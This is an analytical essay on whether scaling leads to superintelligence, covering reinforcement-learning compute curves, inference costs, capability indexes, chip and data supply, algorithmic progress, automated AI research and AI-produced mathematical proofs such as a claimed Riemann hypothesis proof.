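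Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured these returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, C is the compute for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In one set of runs B was about 2. At that value, a sixteenfold increase in compute, from a quarter of M to four times M, takes the model from 6 to 94 per cent of the possible gain. Any further compute can add only the remaining 6 per cent.

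Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They tested the model on mathematics problems they had held back from the training collection, so the result is stronger evidence about new problems of a familiar kind than about unfamiliar kinds.

The ceiling depends on both the training recipe and the size of the model. In one recipe, computing the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A larger model overtook the eight-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and had a much higher ceiling. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't replace a large pretrained model.

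These results weaken Ord's specific numbers. He read his slopes off a few points on graphs without units, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects, and the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of an older one. But a ceiling is in one way worse for scaling than a shallow line, because the line keeps rising. Dario Amodei reports that each doubling of this training adds about the same improvement. That can hold only in the middle of such a curve, unless developers keep raising the ceiling with new tasks, larger models or better algorithms, and they are doing all three.

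It is also unclear how much of the gain is new ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and let them attempt each test problem up to 1,024 times. Training usually improved the first attempt, but on many tests, especially in mathematics, it reduced the number of problems the models solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The models had become more reliable at what they could already do but lost some rarer approaches that certain problems needed.

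On BoxNet puzzles, which the original model hardly ever solved, training raised the share that one of the models solved at the first attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also found that about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 answers by the original model to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the strategy was new, and their theory explains the wider coverage without any new strategies.

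Greater reliability still helps a great deal in long tasks, as the table of 100-step tasks shows. It less obviously leads to discoveries that no amount of sampling from the pretrained model would produce. But the two models were small and trained only briefly, so the balance could be different in the largest systems.

### Paying for every answer

In Ord's comparison, test-time compute gives better returns than reinforcement learning, but its cost recurs with every use. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet 3.6 and found that the new training helped somewhat even when answers were the same length. Most of the improvement came from the model writing about 30 times as much before answering.

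Ord's December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked at how this affects the price of work. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that rates AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Human work has a roughly constant hourly price, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The length of task each AI agent could manage eventually stopped growing, however much more compute it used.

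At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 for each hour of human work they replaced, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost much more on tasks near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. Ord warns that METR only estimated OpenAI's prices, so the figures for GPT-5 and o3 may be several times too high.

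All of these models are now old, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If the price fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may not show this.

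High initial prices therefore delay everyday use more than they delay discovery. Nobody will pay $50,000 for routine software that an engineer could write for $5,000, but a company might pay a thousand times as much for a new drug. The plateau in METR's chart matters more for superintelligence, because money doesn't help once a model stops benefiting from more time.

### GPT-4.5 and Mythos

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale is partly a convention, so five points near the top may not represent the same gain in intelligence as five near the bottom. We can still use it to compare models from early 2025, when some labs were still enlarging pretraining and others had turned to reasoning.

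| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | No | 129.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 137.5 |

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of larger pretraining alone. OpenAI called it its largest model yet but disclosed neither its size nor its training compute. In Epoch AI's data, it scored about eight points above GPT-4o. The best models without long reasoning improved by six points a year, and GPT-4.5 scored almost exactly what two years at that rate would give, starting from GPT-4's 126.2 in March 2023. Pretraining was still working, but the model seemed disappointing because o1 had already scored five points higher.

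The two DeepSeek models show why laboratories changed course. DeepSeek made R1 from the same pretrained network as V3, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model, used less than 4 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. R1 also writes much longer answers, so part of its gain comes from test-time compute. Even so, a small amount of extra training achieved nearly as much as a new generation of pretraining. GPT-4.1 then matched GPT-4.5 within seven weeks at a small fraction of the price, so better methods could replace much of whatever the extra size had added.

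Since the first reasoning models, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's April 2026 study found a similar acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly test mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The study also can't separate the effects of longer answers, more reinforcement learning and training models to reason, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

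Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, looked like another break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own version of the index, puts it about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. On the previous trend, that gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of how much progress accelerated depends heavily on where the new trend begins. Starting it at Opus 4.5 gives a factor of 1.9, and starting it one model later gives 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that most of the tests are internal to Anthropic and that few tests link them to the public ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

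Anthropic doesn't disclose how large Mythos is or how much compute went into its training, so outsiders can only guess at what caused its jump in ability. A larger network would explain why Mythos cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's previous best model, although price also reflects demand and profit. The jump could also have come from better reinforcement learning, or from Anthropic catching up after a slow period. Scores on the public index fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos that Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April. A gain of fourteen points a year from o1's score would reach about 163 by June, so the field as a whole stayed on trend even though Mythos was a leap for Anthropic.

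By November, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. Epoch AI tested these two and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work* page.

The secrecy extends well beyond one company. The largest training run whose size Epoch AI lists as known is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations, although models that score more than 15 points higher on the index have since appeared. Published scaling laws come from models whose makers report everything, and nobody outside the laboratories can check whether the same laws describe the best systems.

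### Chips

Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant and says they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

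Sales that grow sixfold a year increase a hundredfold in about two and a half years, while sales that grow 2.5-fold a year take five years to do so. Genewein and colleagues assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which includes a combined factor of 3.75 for hardware and spending. If that factor is really 2.5, effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes about two years and three months instead of two years. Better algorithms reduce the slowdown considerably, provided that they keep improving at the old rate.

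Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than chip sales. Leading developers can keep this up for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a developer that starts with a tenth of all AI compute and quadruples its use every year, while the total grows 2.5-fold, would need every chip in the world within five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute still goes to other uses, so leading developers have some room to increase their share. It also says that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster build-up would require dramatic economic changes.

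The supply of computing power looks better for running models than for training them. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That favours using more test-time compute and running many copies over doing bigger training runs.

### Data

Pretraining needs text as well as chips. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would need about 40 trillion tokens, compared with the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla. With a hundred times that compute, a model would need 400 trillion. People don't write ten times more every few years, so at some point text will run short even if there are enough chips.

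Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could generate their own training material by acting in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on only about 53,000 mathematics problems, repeating them many times, and the model learned from its own new attempts. Training this way is limited by the supply of good problems with answers that a program can check, rather than by the supply of text. The ceilings Khatri and colleagues found show that repeating the same problems eventually stops improving the model.

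Another option is to train a model on solutions that a different model wrote. Cheng and colleagues tried this with 40,000 mathematical solutions from the Chinese model Qwen3-32B. A smaller Qwen model trained on them improved in some areas of knowledge and planning but got worse at many other tasks. Google's Gemma, trained on the same solutions, got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the trained model matches the one that wrote the solutions. Synthetic data can extend the supply of training data, but it isn't interchangeable with human text. It is easiest to filter in fields where software can detect mistakes.

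### Power and money

AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much power as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Data centres concentrate that demand in a few places, which has made them unpopular. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Companies can build elsewhere, so such votes are more likely to delay construction and raise costs than to set a fixed limit on growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has still doubled every seven months since August 2024.

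Finance could tighten sooner. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and investors became less willing to fund them during the autumn. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, which Reuters linked to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the American midterm elections would slow construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

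Sales are growing fast enough to ease some of these worries. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. If revenue keeps growing faster than the cost of compute, developers can pay for more of their chips from sales and depend less on the stock market. Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales relies on Nvidia's accounts up to July, so it can't show whether the fall in share prices has made anyone buy less.

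## Where past gains came from, and whether AI can find the next methods

If chips or money run short, better algorithms could still let developers build more capable models with the compute they have. How much this would help depends on whether better algorithms have produced progress on their own or mainly because compute was growing too.

Researchers separate the gains from algorithms and compute by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score, as in the AlexNet comparison. Suppose a model built with the methods of 2020 needs 800 units of compute for some score, and a model built with the methods of 2022 needs 100. Better algorithms have cut the requirement eightfold in two years, or halved it every eight months. If the largest training runs also grew 16-fold in those two years, effective compute grew 128-fold, which is seven doublings, three from algorithms and four from extra compute.

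*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found almost exactly these rates. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in which each parameter and each token counts for a little more every year. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, this reduced the compute needed 22,000-fold, while the compute actually used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the total growth. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed sevenfold, with a margin of error from three to 46.

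No model in their data achieved a 22,000-fold saving. The figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years, on the assumption that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues warned that this assumption might be wrong.

### Two changes that paid off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, swapped one modern component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components cut compute by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7. Including other researchers' estimates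 for untested changes, such as better data, the total gain at this small scale was still less than a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures at several sizes. Before the transformer, a leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. They then extended both error curves to 2023 training budgets and added the effect of Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to balance model size and data.

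| Change | Compute saved at 2023 budgets | Share of the saving, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from an experiment whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the curves by 25 per cent, the two large changes still made up most of the saving. That result contradicts, for the period up to 2023, Genewein and colleagues' view that most algorithmic progress came from many small changes.

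Better data may explain a good part of what remains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold over the six years, far less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two. The recipes start with GPT-2, so these figures exclude any gains from the switch to the transformer. Patel and Han also think their small models understate the value of design changes that keep very large training runs from breaking down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now accepts that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might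 come from a handful of changes that work best at scale.

The size of the gain also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this makes a model twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, whatever the model's size. A series of ever larger models of this kind therefore shows no algorithmic progress when compared with an ordinary transformer. The same series improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but only because the models are getting larger.

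These results make it hard to choose between scale and architecture. Developers' million-fold increase in compute would have achieved far less with the LSTM, and the transformer would have reduced the compute they needed perhaps eightfold if their budgets had stayed small. Amodei's view that clever techniques matter little fits most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not the transformer. Critics who want a new architecture can point to the 352-fold saving, but most of it appeared only because developers paid for enormous training runs.

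Forecasts that multiply separate growth rates for compute and algorithms could be too high. If chip sales grow more slowly, algorithmic progress will probably slow as well, so effective compute would grow by less than the 7.5-fold a year calculated earlier. An invention that helps only at scale may also look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test, and a start-up with a promising architecture might not be able to afford the larger experiment needed to show that it works.

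### Leaving the invention to AI

Believers in scaling can answer that scaled-up models only have to become good enough at AI research to find the missing method themselves, whether that is continual learning, a new architecture or something nobody has thought of. Situational Awareness' influential essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a future in which laboratories run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers day and night. By September 2026 the idea had support well beyond the laboratories. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and from scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, that automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion".

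The argument relies on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of a model's efficiency takes 12 months. A laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and in the best case research goes twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, whereas if each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

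If the fast version of this arithmetic continued indefinitely, it would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. Ord's essay *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this can happen only if the time to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, but training runs and experiments take time. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, so the loop's effect could still be dramatic.

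For the loop to speed up much, AI has to do nearly all of the research. If agents did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only five times faster. The number of experiments would also be limited, because adding agents doesn't add chips to test their ideas on. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this limit more serious. If the benefits of the most valuable inventions appear only in large training runs, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could miss them however many researchers it had.

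In a July note, two researchers list data, compute and experiments among the things that might make an acceleration fizzle out (METR, 2026). They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

Their note also points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Altman as writing last year that the field had reached a "larval version" of it. That is plausible in the first, weaker sense, but it doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself.

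### What the laboratories' own figures suggest

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed evidence. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

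Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that the loop is weak. Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, points out that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Each doubling in AI use thus went with about 7 per cent more experiments. The count doesn't measure the quality of the experiments, and a well-chosen one may be worth ten poor ones. But it does suggest that a shortage of code was not the main constraint on researchers.

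Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. A loop just strong enough to sustain itself would double the speed of research each time. A loop five to ten times weaker would raise that speed by only 7 to 15 per cent, so the next doubling would take nearly twice as long unless the laboratory added people or chips. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports their finding that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

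Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published less than six weeks later, casts doubt on that. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guess that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

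A separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this would more than double a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

If research speed doubles once and then stays there, superintelligence comes sooner, but there is no self-sustaining intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's estimate covers too short a period to show that it does.

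The believers' argument doesn't depend on an explosion, however. AI only has to find the missing method eventually, and a weak loop might do that in ten years instead of two. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt the shortest forecasts, but a much weaker reason to think scaling won't lead to superintelligence.

### Good at AI research, but at what else?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a laboratory could automate AI research completely and still not get a system that is good at everything else. Models become good at what they practise, and programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. There is no public record of every step in closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group,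 so a more efficient learner would still lack the data it needs.

Automated researchers could try to simulate the missing practice, but they could not reliably tell whether they had succeeded. Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Even in programming, he reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass one well-known automatically graded test. In a market or an election, the right answer depends on what millions of people will choose, and nobody knows that until they choose. Reed concludes that superintelligence is possible but will require putting AI to work throughout the economy, which takes years.

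Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers objections of this kind, including the claim that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job. It searches thoroughly for a data shortage that would stop the acceleration and concludes that shortages would only slow it down. People learn from much less data than models do, which gives this view some support. If automated researchers found a way for models to learn from as little data, companies wouldn't first need a complete record of every profession.

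Reed doubts they could find it without a varied set of real problems to test it on. He may be too pessimistic, because a laboratory could test a learning method on newly invented games and programming languages, or on historical records that the model hadn't seen. A method that learned quickly from all of these would probably be useful in many jobs. But such tests would be weak evidence of how well it would learn to design a climate treaty.

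### Can current systems invent their successors?

Some doubts go further than Reed's. If Lerchner's abstraction barrier is real, artificial researchers could recombine known ideas but never form the new concept that a better method might require. Running more of them would then only produce more variations on the transformer. Systems that can't learn continually might still invent continual learning, since people often build machines with abilities they lack themselves, but this limitation could slow the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

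Patel's optimism comes largely from mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem this year. Smith quotes his argument that AI research is similar, because it also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and researchers can check the results. AI has already improved AI in some ways. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on. Genewein and colleagues add that it found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in a neural network. *Recursive self-improvement* reports that a group of agents set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy worked unassisted for three days and made his already very fast program for training GPT-2 about 10 per cent faster.

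A 10 per cent gain is useful, but it is closer to the gains from small component changes in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments than to the gain from the transformer. Automated researchers might make up for this by trying thousands of small changes. They could also improve training data. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observes that many past data improvements are the kind a system could find simply by training models on different text and comparing the results. If so, AI could repeat much of the progress since 2019 without inventing a new architecture.

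A discovery on the scale of the transformer is harder to check than a proof. Software can verify a formal proof cheaply, but an architecture may need expensive training runs before its advantage shows. Gundlach and colleagues' experiment gives some hope, since they could see the transformer pulling ahead in models of under 30 million parameters. But they already knew which two designs to compare. An architecture that overtook the transformer only at a very large size would have looked like a failure in models that small. An AI searching for new architectures would have to predict such a reversal from small models or persuade someone to pay for a large one.

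## What scaled models can and cannot do now

Whether AI can find its own successor depends partly on how inventive and reliable it already is. Critics of scaling have predicted that larger language models would never gain certain abilities, or wouldn't for many years. Several of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Scaling made little progress on ARC, Chollet's set of coloured-grid puzzles, for about five years. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent, and Chollet argued in June that larger language models alone would not get much further. In December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the test's spending limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but said that more compute for GPT-4 could not have produced this result. Reinforcement learning had taught o3 to reason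 at length before answering. His prediction was right about larger pretraining but did not hold for language models in general.

The second version of the test, released in March 2025, had harder puzzles, and the leading models solved under 5 per cent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 could solve about half. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. People can finish these games, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch. Those models are older than the ones that produced this autumn's mathematics, so the launch score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

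### From small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis

Critics were most confident that models lacked the ability to make original discoveries, and until recently the evidence supported them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. The mathematicians published these findings in November 2025. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, noted that an expert might have obtained any single result in a few months.

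In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, added ten results on long-standing open problems. In the autumn, AI proved three of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science.

The first of these, the Unique Games Conjecture, concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as splitting a network in two so that as many connections as possible run between the two parts. A fast method always finds at least about 88 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a huge class of problems thought to be hard can also be solved quickly. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October along with hundreds of other results.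 Aaronson (2026) counted 372 in *The Mathocalypse*, although other counts go as high as 706.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025.

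The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 130 more. The hypothesis implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which for a million is 1,000. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it.

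Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a date in the 2040s as recently as July, and 2035 a week before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In August, when Claude raised the share of zeros proved to lie where the hypothesis requires from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

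### How the proofs came about

People contributed far more to some results than to others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. All the proofs in the table have a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument.

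| Result | What people are known to have contributed | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | Prepared the manuscripts with the model | Lean, for each result |
| Unique Games, October | A single prompt for most results in the same release | Lean |
| Local smoothing, October | Chose how to release it, with advice from outside experts | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Months of guidance from Alpöge | Lean, several independent checkers and mathematicians who repeated the checks |

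OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that was more than 50 years old, but people chose the problem for it. Some of its instructions were simple, such as not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the cost OpenAI published for the August results. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found all ten solutions using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000, or $200 per solution. That figure excludes the model's training and the failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but hadn't disclosed how many. The number matters because ten successes in 20 attempts would be much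 more impressive than ten in 10,000.

Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as computer code, about 17 million lines written in Lean. The versions in ordinary prose were over 250,000 pages long. To trust such a proof, mathematicians must confirm that the code states the right theorem, runs, proves what it states and doesn't exploit a fault in Lean. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed, with no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. A second, independently written checking program also accepted the proof. Five days after the announcement, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

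A proof that has been checked may still be hard to understand. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with AI systems from three companies, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove outright. An October result, which limited how far the zeros can lie from their expected position, was easier to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already worked through its proof.

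The written argument and the Lean code may also differ. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion doesn't correspond to the written proof. In such a case, the theorem can be true even if the explanation is wrong. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as of 20 November, none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction, while several without them had.

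In 2022 Gary Marcus listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029, including converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. Models now do this for research-level mathematics, so that prediction has largely failed three years early. A small part of it still holds, because in the Navier–Stokes case the model proved the same theorem by another route instead of converting the proof it was given.

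### Do models only recombine known ideas?

Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs told Transformer that a language model can't generate truly new ideas by itself, because its architecture and weights are fixed. He thinks it needs help from a symbolic procedure. The August proofs used such a procedure, Lean, but they don't clearly support him. By OpenAI's account, the model found its arguments first and translated them into Lean afterwards, so Lean confirmed the discoveries but did not produce them. However, the model may have been trained with similar software.

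The Unique Games proof is good evidence against the claim that models only rearrange what they have read. It relies on a code, a way of writing down information with enough redundancy that checking a few places can detect errors. Earlier work on the problem used two well-known codes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She gave her judgement within a day of the release, and someone may still trace the code to an older idea.

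Several other results contradict what experts believed, which a system that merely averaged human opinion would not do. The usual way of multiplying two square tables of numbers takes eight times as much work when the tables are twice as wide. Many computer scientists were confident that the best possible method would need only about four times as much. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proofs that the factor is about 4.8. In October OpenAI found a method that achieves this, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Aaronson had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

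OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also reports a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI compares such manuscripts to raw research data, which people still have to turn into understanding.

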